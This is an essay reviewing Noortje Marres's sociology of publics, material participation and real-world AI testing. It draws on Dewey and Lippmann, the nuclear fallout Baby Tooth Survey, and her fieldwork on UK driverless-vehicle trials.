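# Noortje Marres on how AI is tested and governed

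## Marres's account of publics and participation

Developers now test artificial intelligence (AI) in streets, schools and hospitals as well as in laboratories. Noortje Marres, a sociologist and philosopher of science and technology at the University of Warwick, argues that these trials affect society as well as the machines, but that their designers set them up to assess only the machines. *Beyond the Lab*, the university's outline of her research fellowship on the subject, calls the usual approach to accountability technology-centric because it covers only how well the machine does its job.

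Marres works in science and technology studies (STS), which examines how science, technology and society shape one another. She wrote her doctoral thesis, *No issue, no public* (2005), at the University of Amsterdam, with the French sociologist and philosopher Bruno Latour as co-supervisor. She later taught at Goldsmiths in London and published two books, *Material Participation* (2012) and *Digital Sociology* (2017). According to her profile at the International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), she now studies technology testing outside the laboratory. *Co-existence or displacement* (Marres, 2020) reports her fieldwork on driverless-car trials in three English cities. Her account of AI trials depends on her early work on democracy, which dealt with who takes part in public affairs, over what, and by what means.

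### Lippmann and Dewey

In *The Phantom Public* (1925), the American journalist Walter Lippmann argued that citizens could not do what democratic theory required of them. If government is to carry out the will of the people, the people need sound opinions on trade tariffs, transport, social security and many other matters, and Lippmann thought nobody in a complex industrial society had them. He concluded that officials should govern with the help of experts, and that the public should step in only when officials fail to settle an affair, and then only to support one side or the other. Marres (2006), in *Public (Im)potence*, remarks that this makes the public look rather weak. Newspapers, radio and polls have to extract a yes or a no from a mass of scattered concerns, and it is hard to see how such a weak public could put pressure on a government, as publics sometimes do.

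The philosopher John Dewey reviewed Lippmann's book in the year it came out. *Le Public et ses problèmes* (Gautier, 2015) recounts that he thought the problem serious enough to deserve a longer reply, which became *The Public and Its Problems* (1927). Dewey accepted much of the diagnosis but would not give up public participation, so he had to redefine what a public is. He started from the fact that dealings between some people affect others who had no part in them. When these indirect consequences are serious enough that it seems necessary to deal with them systematically, everyone affected forms a public. For example, a contract between a factory and its coal merchant is a private matter until the smoke reaches the next village. The villagers can then become a public without having expertise or a common will.

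### Issue publics

In *Issues spark a public into being*, Marres (2005) draws attention to what the subtitle calls a "key but often forgotten point" of the debate between Dewey and Lippmann. Both thought that people get involved in politics because a problem has arisen that existing institutions cannot handle. Many readers have instead taken Dewey for an early theorist of deliberation, in which citizens reason their way towards agreement. *The Issues Deserve More Credit* (Marres 2007) applied Dewey and Lippmann's idea to STS. Scholars there had shown that public controversies over science and technology help to spell out an issue and find it a place in society, but they had not fully explained why this should matter to democracy. Marres argued that it matters because controversies let people whom the institutions have failed take part in politics.

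For Marres, an issue public is a set of people and organisations that a problem draws together, often as opponents. *On the Legitimate Means for Political Action*, a critical paper on Marres and Dewey, illustrates this with a petrochemical company that dumps waste in a wood. Neighbours notice the smell, farmers downstream can no longer water their crops from the river, and fishing communities on the other side of the world lose their catch. These people have never met, and they want different things. The fishers would like a ban on every chemical that harms fish, but that would hurt the farmers, who use pesticides. In Marres's terms, the problem implicates its public jointly and antagonistically.

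Nobody picks the members of an issue public. An electorate, by contrast, exists before any particular problem does, the law fixes its membership, and the same people vote on everything. The organiser of a consultation assembles a stakeholder group from parties whose interest is already on record. A polling firm picks its sample to mirror a population, and respondents may never have thought about the matter before being asked. Marres treats a poll as one of several ways a public may express itself, along with mass demonstrations and media debates. She adds that critics who can show that a public is "only the environmentalists" have shown that it is an interest group. A public has force partly because its opponents cannot tell who else might join.

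Marres derives a standard for democratic politics from this. When an institution mishandles an issue, opening it to outsiders lets them contest the institution's definition of the issue, brings their incompatible interests into view, and allows them to look for another institution that can deal with it. If the issue is closed off instead, the definition stays wrong and no settlement will hold. Marres calls this a democratic deficit. In her view, participation is valuable chiefly because people cannot understand an issue properly without it.

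*On the Legitimate Means for Political Action* objects that openness does nothing to make power more equal. In the disputes over smoking, acid rain and climate change, corporations spent large sums to draw attention away from their own responsibility, partly through public debate. Marres sets aside the second half of Dewey's book, on democracy as a form of community life, and the paper argues that this leaves her no way to tell a legitimate settlement from a victory by the richest party. The criticism is strong, and it also applies to trials of AI, where a car company and a pedestrian may belong to the same public but have very unequal means.

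### Material participation

Lippmann's busy citizen still needs a way to take part in politics, and political theorists have mostly favoured speech. In *Materials and Devices of the Public*, Marres and Lezaun (2011) trace this preference to a classical view in which a man became a citizen by leaving work and household behind, and which excluded slaves and women as too involved with things. Marres instead treats involvement with things as a way to participate. Her term "material participation" means taking part in public affairs through things and everyday practices, as well as through speech or voting. Marres and Lezaun focus on cases where people openly present an object as a means of taking part and others dispute whether it is one, rather than on the truism that politics needs ballot boxes and buildings.

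*Material Participation* (Marres, 2012) takes its cases from smart meters, demonstration eco-homes and green gadgets. The clearest case is everyday carbon accounting, which means reckoning the emissions of ordinary activities while doing them. *The costs of public involvement* (Marres, 2011) discusses it at length. One device, the Green Orb, is a lamp that glows green when the national power grid has spare capacity and red when it does not, so that people in an office can see whether it is a good time to boil the kettle. The lamp breaks tea-making down into conditions that the tea drinker normally ignores, such as the supply of electricity and the emissions at that hour, and puts it together again as an activity in which they count. Marres calls this the "change of no change", since the tea itself stays the same.

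Participation of this kind can become minimal. The Royal Society of Arts, a British charity, ran a trial with the oil company BP in which members of an online carbon-trading scheme used loyalty cards at petrol stations, so that the system could deduct carbon units from their accounts automatically. Most were enthusiasts who knew what they had joined. The project leader nevertheless told Marres, as a point in the scheme's favour, that participants "didn't even need to know that they were participating in it". Marres is wary of such promises of ease, and recalls the historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan's finding that manufacturers sold washing machines as a way to save labour, but the machines helped to generate more laundry, and this extra work went uncounted.

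Members of a carbon rationing group in the London boroughs of Hackney and Islington added up their train tickets and energy bills every month and told one another how hard it was to cut down. One had spent a cold winter on a boat and went to the library to use the internet. Another, a gardener, needed her car to move bags of soil for work. The group argued over whether a member who bought "green" electricity deserved a discount, and settled on no more than ten per cent because the supplier was doing so little itself. Its coordinator admitted to Marres that the bookkeeping was a nuisance. The purpose was to be able to ask why government and industry could not manage what people without resources had managed. The group thus used household bookkeeping to dispute who should bear the burden of environmental change.

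The philosopher van Oenen (2012) objected in *Participation as if things mattered* that if the merit of a device is that people can take part without thinking, they learn nothing from it and gain no power to judge for themselves. He argued that the device instead enlists them in a feedback loop that any energy company or ministry could attach to its policy. This seems right about the lamp and the loyalty card, but it fits the Hackney group badly, since its members did little but judge and argue. The examples suggest that a device can either enlist people without their thinking or help them judge for themselves, and that much depends on whether its users can dispute what it is for.

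### Participation without a choice

*Infrastructural Participation in Digital Societies*, by Marres, Winthereik and colleagues, examines participation that people can hardly refuse, unlike that of the carbon group, whose members had chosen to join. It defines infrastructural participation as the structured activities that people must carry out every day for digital infrastructures to work, stay in repair or improve. Its first example is a parking machine in north London that the council had replaced with an app, and on which somebody had written "No phone!!". Another comes from Denmark, where primary schools in about half the municipalities were using Google's education software in the early 2020s. Pupils could not decline the laptops it ran on, so they had to supply data to Google to attend school. After a father complained, the data protection authority banned the laptops in his municipality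 in 2022 and later in all municipalities, but Danish pupils still had to use Google services in 2025.

Generative AI is the starkest case Marres and colleagues discuss. Developers train large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, on huge quantities of text collected from the web, so everyone who has published something online has become a participant in AI development, willing or not. Marres and colleagues class this as extractive participation, in which technology companies turn people's data, work and attention into a resource without paying them, recognising them or giving them any open part in the outcome. They also insist that the practice is older than the current models. On Zooniverse, a website for volunteer research, some 2.7 million people have made about 787 million classifications of galaxies and other material, and such classifications can be used to train software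 to do the work instead.

Participation may no longer be the right word. Members of a carbon rationing group do something about an issue, whereas a person whose old forum posts are in a training set does nothing about it and may never hear of it. The word is worth keeping if it implies that people who contribute to a system have some claim to a say in it, and Marres and colleagues appear to use it in this sense. They ask whether participation is deliberate or inadvertent, whether people can opt out, and above all whose ends it serves. Technology-centric participation improves the system and its owners' returns, while society-centric participation serves the aims of people in different positions. Their examples of something better are modest. For instance, under European data protection law, a user of the social network X can ask for the data the company holds on them, find out which gender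 its software has assigned them, and have it corrected. They also concede that research on material publics has seldom tried to evaluate them, which partly answers van Oenen's complaint.

### Who counts as affected

If a public consists of the people affected by a problem, someone has to identify them, which is difficult with a new technology because nobody yet knows its effects. Dewey's definition makes a public depend on a judgment that certain consequences need looking after, but it does not specify who makes that judgment. Leaving it to experts would mean returning to Lippmann's position, while accepting everyone who feels aggrieved would turn any complaint into a public problem.

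*The analytical space where 'publics' meet 'problems'* (Carrigan, 2019) quotes a passage of *Material Participation* in which Marres credits the pragmatists of Dewey's school with correcting two opposite errors. The first is to suppose that issues are simply "out there" and that adequate expertise will reveal them, when a public problem also requires people to mobilise around it. The second is to treat the problem as wholly internal to the public. No one can therefore draw the boundary of a public beforehand, because drawing it is part of what the public does. The thesis explains how this happens. Once an issue is open, outsiders can redefine it, and a new definition brings in new people. In the waste example, fishers who are on nobody's list of interested parties join the public by showing that the poison reaches them.

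Marres's account explains well how a problem that has already done harm acquires its public, but it is less helpful before the harm occurs. People can push their way into an issue only if they know it exists and have the time and standing to push, so the objection about unequal power applies here too. An official deciding whom to consult about a trial can't get a list from Marres, but can learn from her that any list is provisional and that people left off it need a way to get on.

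In trials of automated vehicles, companies such as Waymo and Wayve record British streets with cameras and other sensors to train models that predict what the people around a car will do. A pedestrian who crosses the road contributes to the system by the way they walk, even if nobody planned the trial as a test of society. According to Marres and colleagues, who consulted the British code of practice in early 2024, organisations needed no permit for a trial on a public road and no informed consent from passers-by, though trials with local authorities tended to include privacy assessments. Firms also commonly embargoed publicity. By Marres's own theory, the embargo is the most serious of these conditions, because people who do not know about a test cannot opt out of it or form a public around it.

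Marres and colleagues doubt that all participation has to be deliberate, and they do not ask for signed consent from every pedestrian. They want people who cannot avoid taking part to be able to withdraw or file a complaint, and they want the social purposes of such participation stated for each setting. Without these arrangements, the woman at the crossing helps develop the car on terms that others have set.

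## When a trial of AI is also a test of society

At the crossing, the car is plainly on trial. Whether the pedestrian and the customs by which people give way to one another are also on trial depends on what counts as a test. Marres took up that question with David Stark, a sociologist at Warwick and Columbia University. *Put to the Test* (Marres and Stark, 2020) deliberately begins without a restrictive definition. Marres and Stark observe that people hold tests because they cannot know the attributes of things or persons in general or in advance and must establish them case by case. Driving examinations, television pilots, rehearsals and romantic dates all fit this description. Most tests are deliberate, though people sometimes realise only afterwards that they have been through one.

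Earlier work in STS had looked for social life inside the test. In his 1989 study of American missile tests, Donald MacKenzie asked why experts accept most test results as fact, and found much of the answer in conventions shared by accredited practitioners. He opened with the people of Kwajalein, in the Marshall Islands, whom the Pentagon had moved to a crowded islet without a reliable water supply, but he left them out of his account of what was social about the tests. Marres and Stark accept that this suited his purpose, but they propose studying tests by their consequences, which include what happened to the islanders.

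### Tests in society, of society and of its settings

A test in society takes place where people live, work or travel. A test of society changes or reveals social relations and institutions, whether or not its designers meant it to. Either can occur without the other. A council that tries out a new road surface on a quiet street is running a test in society, but the trial may leave social relations there unchanged. The sociologist Joan Robinson, whose research Marres and Stark discuss, found that a home pregnancy test can test a woman's relations with her partner, her employer or her school swimming coach, although the kit detects only whether she is pregnant.

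Marres and Stark also argue that engineers now test the surroundings in which people act by altering those surroundings. Their example is Waze, a navigation app that estimates traffic from data sent by its users' phones. When a jam forms, the app routes most drivers around it but, according to Marres and Stark, sends some into it to measure the disruption. A driver who has asked for the fastest route may thus be used to measure a jam without knowing it. Marres and Stark cite no source for this practice, but their argument depends only on the company's ability to change the conditions for any driver at any time. Drivers can adjust the settings on their screens but not those that determine who is sent where.

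In a field test, the researcher finds an existing place with the right properties and observes something there, accepting less control in return for more authenticity. Waze's engineers instead connect roads to a data centre, so that measurements from some cars change the directions other drivers receive. This means the engineers partly create the traffic they study.

In a controlled experiment the researcher also intervenes, but in a space set apart from ordinary life. Marres and Stark add that the classical view saw it as a weakness if experimenters had to modify the environment to produce an effect, whereas a platform's engineers see the power to influence behaviour as a success. This contrast oversimplifies the history, since laboratory scientists routinely create special conditions to produce effects they could not otherwise see. The firmer difference is that laboratory conditions end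 with the experiment, while people go on driving on the altered road. Similarly, some cancer trials keep their protocols open after publishing results, so that research and treatment continue together.

### What the nuclear tests generated

Marres and Stark use the history of nuclear weapons to work out what it means to study a test by its consequences. The United States exploded its first nuclear device in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945, and the army monitored radiation at ground level up to 200 miles away. In August, Eastman Kodak, in Rochester, New York, found unexplained fogging on batches of photographic film. A Kodak physicist traced the fault to packing paper made from corn husks, and the husks to a farm in Indiana some 1,300 miles from the explosion.

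The Atomic Energy Commission began its own study of long-term fallout in 1949, partly to learn how many bombs could go off before the world reached a "doomsday level". In 1957 it published findings on strontium-90, a radioactive isotope that collects in bone, and the next year the Public Health Service began to monitor radioactivity in air, water and milk. Health officials still did not know how much strontium-90 was getting into people, because established methods required bone samples, which were hard to obtain in large numbers.

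The Greater St. Louis Committee for Nuclear Information, a partnership of citizens and scientists, found a way around this. In December 1958 it announced the Baby Tooth Survey, which asked families to send in children's milk teeth with a card stating the child's date of birth, place of residence and whether the child had been breast-fed or bottle-fed. Dentists, churches, libraries and schools spread the request, and each child received a button that read "I gave my tooth to science". The survey collected almost 15,000 teeth in its first year. Louise Reiss, the physician in charge, reported in *Science* in 1961 that the teeth of children born in 1954 contained four times as much strontium-90 as those of children born in 1951. The survey measured exposure rather than illness, but it showed that fallout had entered the bodies of particular children. President Kennedy telephoned Reiss to acknowledge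 the survey's part in bringing about the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963.

Marres and Stark conclude from this history that "more important than the 'test results' is what results from the test". For the weapons designers, the results were facts about a bomb. But the explosions also led to further tests, of milk, ocean currents, children's teeth and the government's credibility, which different people ran for different purposes. The parents of St. Louis, whom the Commission had exposed to fallout without asking, ended up testing the Commission. Because nobody could opt out of fallout individually, protecting any one person meant protecting everyone, which a ban could do.

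The rule helps an observer know where to look, but it is imprecise about causes. The bombs led to the survey only because people in St. Louis organised it. In another city, or under a government that kept its findings secret, the same explosions might have resulted in no counter-test.

### How a trial can weaken the means of judging it

Marres's 2025 article *How Tech Trials Put Society to the Test*, in *Theory, Culture & Society*, applies this way of thinking to street tests of automated vehicles and police pilots of facial recognition. Marres argues that trials turn society into a testing ground while dismantling the conditions for evaluating technology "from the standpoint of social life".

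The first, which is hard to dispute, is that a trial changes its setting. When police park a camera van in a shopping street and compare faces with a watchlist, they check everyone who walks past. This changes the duties of the police and their relationship with the public. Officers must decide what to do when the software finds a match, the force must decide whom to put on the list, and passers-by can no longer assume that they are anonymous to the police.

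It then holds that the protocol, the organisers' plan for what to measure, does not assess those changes. *Testing 'AI'* (Marres and Sormani, 2023), a conversation between Marres and Philippe Sormani of the University of Lausanne, suggests why. Marres says there that AI researchers treat context mainly as the earlier occurrences of an utterance or interaction in their data. They leave out bodies, materials, the presence of other people and the situations that a system creates once it is in use. Her example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that produced racist remarks after hostile users had trained it to. Marres thinks that Tay exposed a fault of method, because the users' treatment of the chatbot was part of how it worked and belonged in the research. Such cases tend to be treated as problems of ethics instead.

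Sormani makes a related point about the 2016 match in Seoul between the Go champion Lee Sedol and AlphaGo, a program built by DeepMind. The event looked like a contest between two players partly because its organisers kept the rest of the setup out of sight. The broadcast showed the players and commentators but not the control room or the computing infrastructure, and a publicist put the AlphaGo laptop under the desk.

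The last step, from an incomplete protocol to a society that is losing the means to judge, is the most contestable, because an incomplete protocol does not stop anyone else from judging. Marres and Stark do describe a case in which the means of judging shrank. In 2014 the researcher Aleksandr Kogan paid people a dollar each to install a Facebook app and complete a personality questionnaire. About 270,000 people installed it, and through them Kogan harvested between 50 and 87 million profiles, which the firm Cambridge Analytica used for political campaigns. Journalists exposed the affair with the help of outside experts, among them a mathematician who had sent Facebook repeated requests for personal data to find out how it handled them. Facebook responded to the scandal by restricting access for outside software, which broke several research tools and made the next independent test harder.

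Marres has also suggested a subtler way judgment can fail. Pragmatist sociologists write of "trials of explicitness", in which an accident or a deliberate disruption interrupts habit and people have to put into words what they depend on. A test that runs in the background doesn't interrupt habit, so nobody has occasion to do this. RWTH Aachen's *Calendar of Events* (2022) lists a lecture by Marres titled "Trials of implicitness", which appears to refer to this opposite case.

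British institutions have nevertheless judged some trials severely. DeepMind tested Streams, an app that alerts clinicians to acute kidney injury, with the records of about 1.6 million patients of the Royal Free hospital trust in London. In 2017 the Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, found that the trust had broken the law and had not told patients enough. The Commissioner required an audit and a privacy assessment but did not fine the trust or stop it from using the app. Google, DeepMind's owner, decided in 2021 to retire the app. A claim for damages on behalf of all the patients failed in the Court of Appeal in December 2024 because the judges saw no realistic prospect of showing that every member of such a varied group had a valid case.

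Facial recognition has had a similar history. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used it unlawfully. The force had left its officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to send the cameras, and it had not done enough to check whether the software was biased by race or sex. The force resumed regular use in 2023, after the National Physical Laboratory measured how accurately the software recognised people from different groups.

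These outcomes suggest that "dismantle" is too strong as a general description. A regulator and a court could both examine what had happened, though only afterwards and in terms of data protection, discretion and bias. Neither had to assess how the trials affected patients' trust in their hospital or the way people use a street where police scan faces. Measuring the software's accuracy could answer the court's question about bias, but not whether people in Cardiff should have to walk past the cameras. Marres's argument is therefore more convincing as a claim that no one is responsible for assessing these changes than as a claim that trials destroy an ability society used to have.

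### No by design, yes by effect

Marres does not treat every trial as a social experiment. She wrote in 2020 that the driverless-vehicle trials she had observed "do not in their current design qualify as societal tests". The engineers' protocols tested the vehicles' capacities, not social life. She found that the trials still had social effects, and she thought they could become full tests of society if their organisers changed the protocols.

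Five years later, Marres (2025) answered the title question of *Do automated vehicle trials test society?* with "a firm no and yes". The no concerns what the organisers set out to learn. It rests on interviews with British experts, whose testing remained centred on the vehicle. Some could conceive of testing for social aspects only in a simulator. The yes concerns what happened to the people around the trials. It rests on work with people who live or work in a West Midlands test area, where the trials raised significant challenges for local communities without bringing them demonstrable benefits in the present.

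But this position is in some tension with the bolder essay she wrote with Stark, in which they argue that today's tests directly and deliberately modify the social environment. That describes platform companies well, since they employ people to study trust and work out how to increase it. It describes the vehicle engineers less well. They want data on how pedestrians move, but otherwise they resemble the weapons designers of the 1950s, for whom, as Marres and Stark put it, human beings were part of the environment in which the test took place.

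### Whether "test" covers too much

Calling a trial of driverless vehicles a test of society may add little if a date and a rehearsal are also tests. Marres and Stark's epigraph is Dewey's remark that whatever exists is subject to tests by its surroundings, which would include a roof exposed to the weather. So broad a definition helps sociologists notice effects that a trial's protocol omits, but it is less useful to regulators, who have to decide which activities need permission.

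Mollen (2025), in *Prototype Ethics*, a doctoral thesis from Delft University of Technology, defines real-world research more narrowly, as studying an intervention in the setting where people will eventually use it, or a similar one, to gather data on its performance or effects. This definition includes self-driving cars on public roads, predictive policing and experiments on social media users, but not dates. How an activity is classified can affect which ethical rules apply. Mollen quotes the legal scholar Ryan Calo, who complained in 2013 that academics who experiment on people must follow robust ethical rules, while a company that uses the same techniques on thousands of consumers need not.

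Marres can keep her wider sense of "test" if she says in each case which relation is at stake and how anyone could tell what happened to it. Robinson's study of the pregnancy test does this, and so does the tooth survey. But readers of *Put to the Test* could easily come away with a general claim that AI is testing society, which specifies neither.

Another objection is that an experiment requires an intention to learn something. A factory whose smoke damages people's lungs has harmed them without experimenting on them, because nobody released the smoke to learn anything. The social effects of AI trials may likewise be side effects. Marres already concedes this about the design of the trials when she answers "no". The nuclear case shows that a side effect can later become the object of a test. Once the St. Louis committee began to measure strontium-90 in teeth, it was using the explosions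 to learn what bombs did to children. But the committee was running that experiment, not the weapons designers.

The Delft philosopher Ibo van de Poel also calls the release of a technology an experiment, but because its effects are unknown, not because anyone intends to experiment. As Marres reports, van de Poel and colleagues hold that people learn what a technology does to society only gradually, once it is in use. They cite Autopilot, the driver-assistance system that Tesla released early, acknowledged to be experimental and could improve using drivers' experience. Van de Poel's 2016 ethical framework sets conditions for such experiments, including approval by democratically legitimate bodies. It also requires that subjects know about the experiment, can influence how it runs and when it stops, and can withdraw. On this view, a company cannot excuse an effect as unintended, since the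 likelihood of unforeseen effects was the reason for treating the release as an experiment.

This gives an official something to check, which Marres's account of testing does not. But somebody must still decide which benefits and hazards to watch for, and Marres thinks trials go wrong at this step. She later proposed a Durkheim test, in which a community judges a technology by its own aims, to settle who decides.

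Some of van de Poel's conditions are also hard to meet in a street. Mollen argues that researchers in an open environment struggle to identify their subjects, so they cannot ask each one for consent or let each one withdraw without severely changing the research. Strictly enforcing the usual norms would rule out many trials, including some useful ones, so Mollen calls for new rules that fit such research. Fallout posed a more severe form of this problem, because strontium-90 is harder to avoid than a trial street. But where avoiding the street is the only way to withdraw, a collective decision about whether to hold the trial protects people better than individual consent.

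Dewey's ideas can also support a defence of experiments with AI. In *A call for democratic experimentation with AI*, Jensen and Ratner (2024) defend what they call "experimentation in the wild", which happens beyond, alongside or in conflict with technology companies' plans for their users. They argue from four cases that such experiments multiply the perspectives on AI and the stakes people have in it, and so are democratic in Dewey's sense of continuing collective inquiry and contestation. They do not defend every trial in a public place. They contrast their cases with companies that treat users as beta-testers, and they want legitimate experiments to address real controversies, give stakeholders a say and allow for many different purposes.

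The Baby Tooth Survey, to which any family in St. Louis could contribute a tooth, comes close to these ideals. The artist James Bridle also came close, on a small scale, by trapping an autonomous car inside a circle of salt laid on the road. Marres and Stark find that experts now dominate counter-testing, so probably few people can do the same. For example, when the psychologist Michal Kosinski published research in 2017 suggesting that a neural network could tell people's sexual orientation from their faces, a Princeton psychologist and two Google researchers responded by surveying 8,000 Americans about features like glasses, beards and eyeshadow. They concluded that the software had picked up the conventions of dating photographs. People who live in a test area for automated vehicles usually have no access to the software or its data, so they can test little more than how the car behaves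 in front of them.

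## What UK street trials showed about situations and relations

Sociologists once thought tests of AI left out social life simply because AI itself did. Steve Woolgar wrote in 1985 that AI research lacked a social theory. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman argued soon afterwards that people act by responding to circumstances as they arise, and that computer systems could not do this. Her best-known case was a photocopier whose built-in help system followed a plan of what users ought to be doing and could not detect when they misunderstood it. Marres uses the term "social deficit" for this charge that AI, or the way people test it, leaves out the social life in which it must operate. Trevor Pinch made a similar point in 1993, observing that a trial of a computer also tests its users, but that developers keep them predictable so that the machine will run smoothly.

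Harry Collins was more hopeful. He proposed in 1990 that an attempt to build an artificial intelligence was already an experiment on sociological questions, such as whether anyone can acquire knowledge without taking part in a community. Marres accepts neither position for the trials of driverless vehicles that began in Britain around 2016, because the engineers who ran them said they were testing what sociologists had accused them of ignoring. The lead engineer in Greenwich told the *Financial Times* that the vehicles would "learn how to get along with city transport". An engineer at Jaguar Land Rover called predicting pedestrians' reactions a massive challenge. Merely repeating that AI ignores society does not answer these claims. Marres therefore asks which parts of social life a trial includes and which it leaves out, and she treats the deficit as a correctable fault in the design of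 trials.

### Marshals, fences and a bike lane

Between February 2016 and November 2018, Marres and her colleagues attended government-funded trials in three places. In Greenwich, London, the GATEway project ran driverless shuttles beside the Thames. The UK Autodrive consortium, which included Jaguar Land Rover, tested cars in Coventry and small passenger pods on footpaths in Milton Keynes. The researchers read the projects' public documents, watched the vehicles, questioned staff and went to industry conferences. Marres and a collaborator also tried to sign up as participants in Greenwich but never received a reply.

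In November 2017, the organisers fenced off a stretch of road in Coventry city centre, and test vehicles drove out of a car park and along it. The media were under an embargo until the test was over, but the *Coventry Telegraph* published a video anyway, and one viewer joked online about how many staff it took to stop people crossing. In Milton Keynes a year later, a marshal in a high-visibility jacket asked Marres to get out of the way of a pod. When she asked whether detecting pedestrians wasn't one of its features, the marshal explained that this was a public demonstration and that the pod had notable guests inside.

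In Milton Keynes, the pods ran on footpaths that cyclists could not use. A councillor told a conference that the law did not allow passenger-carrying vehicles on pedestrian paths, so the regulations would have to turn such paths into roads. In Greenwich, the organisers gave the shuttle its own marked and resurfaced route, which was monitored by cameras and had a high blue fence along part of it. Marres understood that the shuttle did not run when there were too many people about. The magazine *Engineering and Technology* reported that the trial had taken over a riverside bike lane, to the horror of cyclists, and that a group called the Pedestrian Liberation Front was considering a complaint about driverless delivery vans in nearby Woolwich. Marres concludes that the trials promised co-existence between people and machines but displaced people to make room for machines.

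The evidence of displacement is weak support for a claim about how driverless vehicles change cities. Roadworks displace cyclists too, the complaints come from press reports, and Marres grants that many of the precautions made technical sense for a prototype. Her criticism of the experiment is stronger. If marshals clear pedestrians from the path, the trial cannot show whether the vehicle can share space with pedestrians, which is what its organisers said they wanted to know.

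They did study people in other ways. GATEway staff observed and surveyed pedestrians and let passers-by board the shuttle. The Royal College of Art's *D3.2.8 RCA Workshop Trial 1 in vehicle report* describes how the college's researchers recruited 50 people in spring 2017, including non-drivers and people with additional needs, and took them on simulated errands such as a commute and a shopping trip. The researchers found that participants were excited about the technology and wanted it to be practical, comfortable and reliable. These findings are useful to shuttle designers, but the passengers are unlikely to include people who have just lost a bike lane.

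### Who has heard the fire engine

Marres says the trials addressed interaction, in which a vehicle and another road user meet and one detects the other and brakes or gives way. She says they left out relational capacities, the abilities of people and machines to adjust to one another and share a setting. Her clearest example comes from a demonstration at Horiba Mira, a vehicle proving ground in Nuneaton, where guests rode in a car that could receive a warning signal from an approaching fire engine.

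Marres told the driver that making room for a fire engine takes coordination, which is hard when nobody knows who else has received the signal. After a few seconds, the driver replied that the team assumed the system would become mandatory for all cars. Another guest asked whether the fire crew would have to do anything, and was told that they would have a switch to press along with the siren.

A siren works partly because everyone in the street can hear it and knows that the others can hear it too. A driver who sees the car in front hesitate can guess why. A signal that reaches only some vehicles removes this shared knowledge, and making receivers mandatory in cars would still leave out cyclists and pedestrians. The warning system could therefore pass every test of whether the signal arrives and the car responds, even if road users together became worse at clearing a path.

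Marres wants co-existence on the road to cover much more than this, including how people negotiate differences of culture, gender and class, and whether cyclists and drivers can recognise how each depends on the road. She asks whether cyclists, as well as machines, are prepared to share the street. With an idea this broad, it is hard to say what result would count as success. The fire engine example is a better guide to what a relational test might measure, because one can observe whether a mixed group of road users gets out of the way.

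### What a situation is

In *Testing 'AI'*, a conversation held in May 2022 and published a year later, Marres and Sormani discuss situations in the wider sense of what unfolds among people, machines and surroundings in a particular place, as those present experience and manage it. They draw on the French sociologist Louis Quéré, who wrote in 1998 that researchers should distinguish between artefact, environment and context. For Quéré, an environment has no directions of its own, and a situation exists only once people give the environment directions by finding their way about in it. Somebody who is lost is still in an environment but no longer knows how to go on.

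Marres uses these distinctions to ask where a machine's apparent intelligence comes from. In Coventry, the artefact was the car, and its environment included fences, safety cones, a guard who managed the traffic, roadside units with sensors that let vehicles communicate, and road markings the authorities had upgraded so that machines could detect them. Marres argues that the car and its environment together accomplished what the publicity credited to the car. She adds that the division between artefact and environment starts to blur once engineers build part of a vehicle's guidance into the street.

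The changes that helped orient the car also confused the people around it. A fence in the middle of the road stopped pedestrians from crossing in the usual way, and passers-by did not quite understand what was going on. Marres warns that researchers who ask only how an AI system copes with disruption will miss the disruption it causes.

Engineers usually describe the social world as a set of scenarios, such as a child on a bicycle or a van with a birthday cake falling out of the back. They can specify every relevant element of a scenario in advance and check whether the vehicle handles it correctly. One engineer told Marres in 2022 that other road users may not be perfectly rational but still show statistical regularities, and that children implicitly learn physics when they learn how traffic moves. Marres thinks scenarios leave out the ambiguity of situations. She cites the sociologist Erving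 Goffman, for whom a situation raises the question of what is going on, which often has several plausible answers. Engineers have a good reason to want scenarios without ambiguity, since they can't verify that a braking system responds correctly to a situation that can be read in several ways. Marres accepts some division of labour, but she fears it would leave nobody asking whether people want these machines in the street at all.

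Sormani objected that "a disrupted situation remains a social situation". He works in ethnomethodology, the study of the everyday methods by which people make sense of what they are doing together. He gives the example of a Swiss "smart shuttle" trial. The shuttle stopped for no apparent reason while a passenger was admiring how easily it went through narrow places, and the operator remarked that it did the same thing every time. The stop interrupted the ride, but the people on board immediately understood it as a familiar nuisance. Sormani would start from this practical work of making sense of events. He is wary of starting with how capacities are divided between machine and surroundings, because people must recognise what is happening before anyone can say who contributed what. Marres answered that stressing the division has a political use, because a machine looks irreplaceable when it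 gets all the credit. Seeing how tasks are divided reminds people that they could arrange things differently.

Sormani's objection seems right, and it limits what Marres can conclude from a confused scene in Coventry. A pedestrian who hesitates at a fence and then asks the guard the way is still taking part in social life. A narrower version of Marres's criticism still holds, because the pedestrian and the guard did extra work to keep the street usable, and the trial did not count that work. Marcus Burkhardt, in the audience, raised another weakness when he asked why the evidence for such problems always consists of anecdotes about accidents. Marres called the question excellent and agreed that researchers need ways to study situations on a larger scale.

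### Redesigning the test

Marres had already tried to build a different kind of test. In 2016 she and colleagues in design and engineering borrowed a simulator at Warwick in which a real car stands inside a 360-degree screen showing local roads. They first collected tweets about driverless cars between June and September of that year, kept the 662 from users who gave a location in or around Coventry, Birmingham or Warwick, and identified 138 issue terms by hand, including "job creation" and "car for the rich". Students then showed maps of the terms to people on campus and in Coventry city centre to find out what they thought. Marres reports mixed results, since people asked as much about the maps, and why the researchers had used Twitter, as about the cars.

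In December 2016 the team took a small group of social scientists, designers, engineers, policy makers and civil society representatives into the simulator. Participants used sticky notes to attach issues to the car and the projected road, and could add cardboard figures. Someone put a cardboard old lady in the back seat with a note about an imagined dashboard announcement, "old lady on board", and labelled it "stigma". The University of Warwick's *Surfacing Social Aspects of Driverless Cars with Creative Methods* (2017) records other notes, in which participants asked what the rules would be for new forms of road rage and imagined a skateboarder who wants to spook the car but not the old lady.

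The workshop cannot support Marres's conclusion that autonomous vehicles elicit social dynamics such as stigmatisation. The participants were mostly professionals who already knew the debates, and they imagined how an elderly passenger might feel without an elderly passenger to ask. The workshop produced a list of possibilities that a later test could examine. The organisers admitted that they could not tell which issues most deserved further work, and that sorting them would have taken another day.

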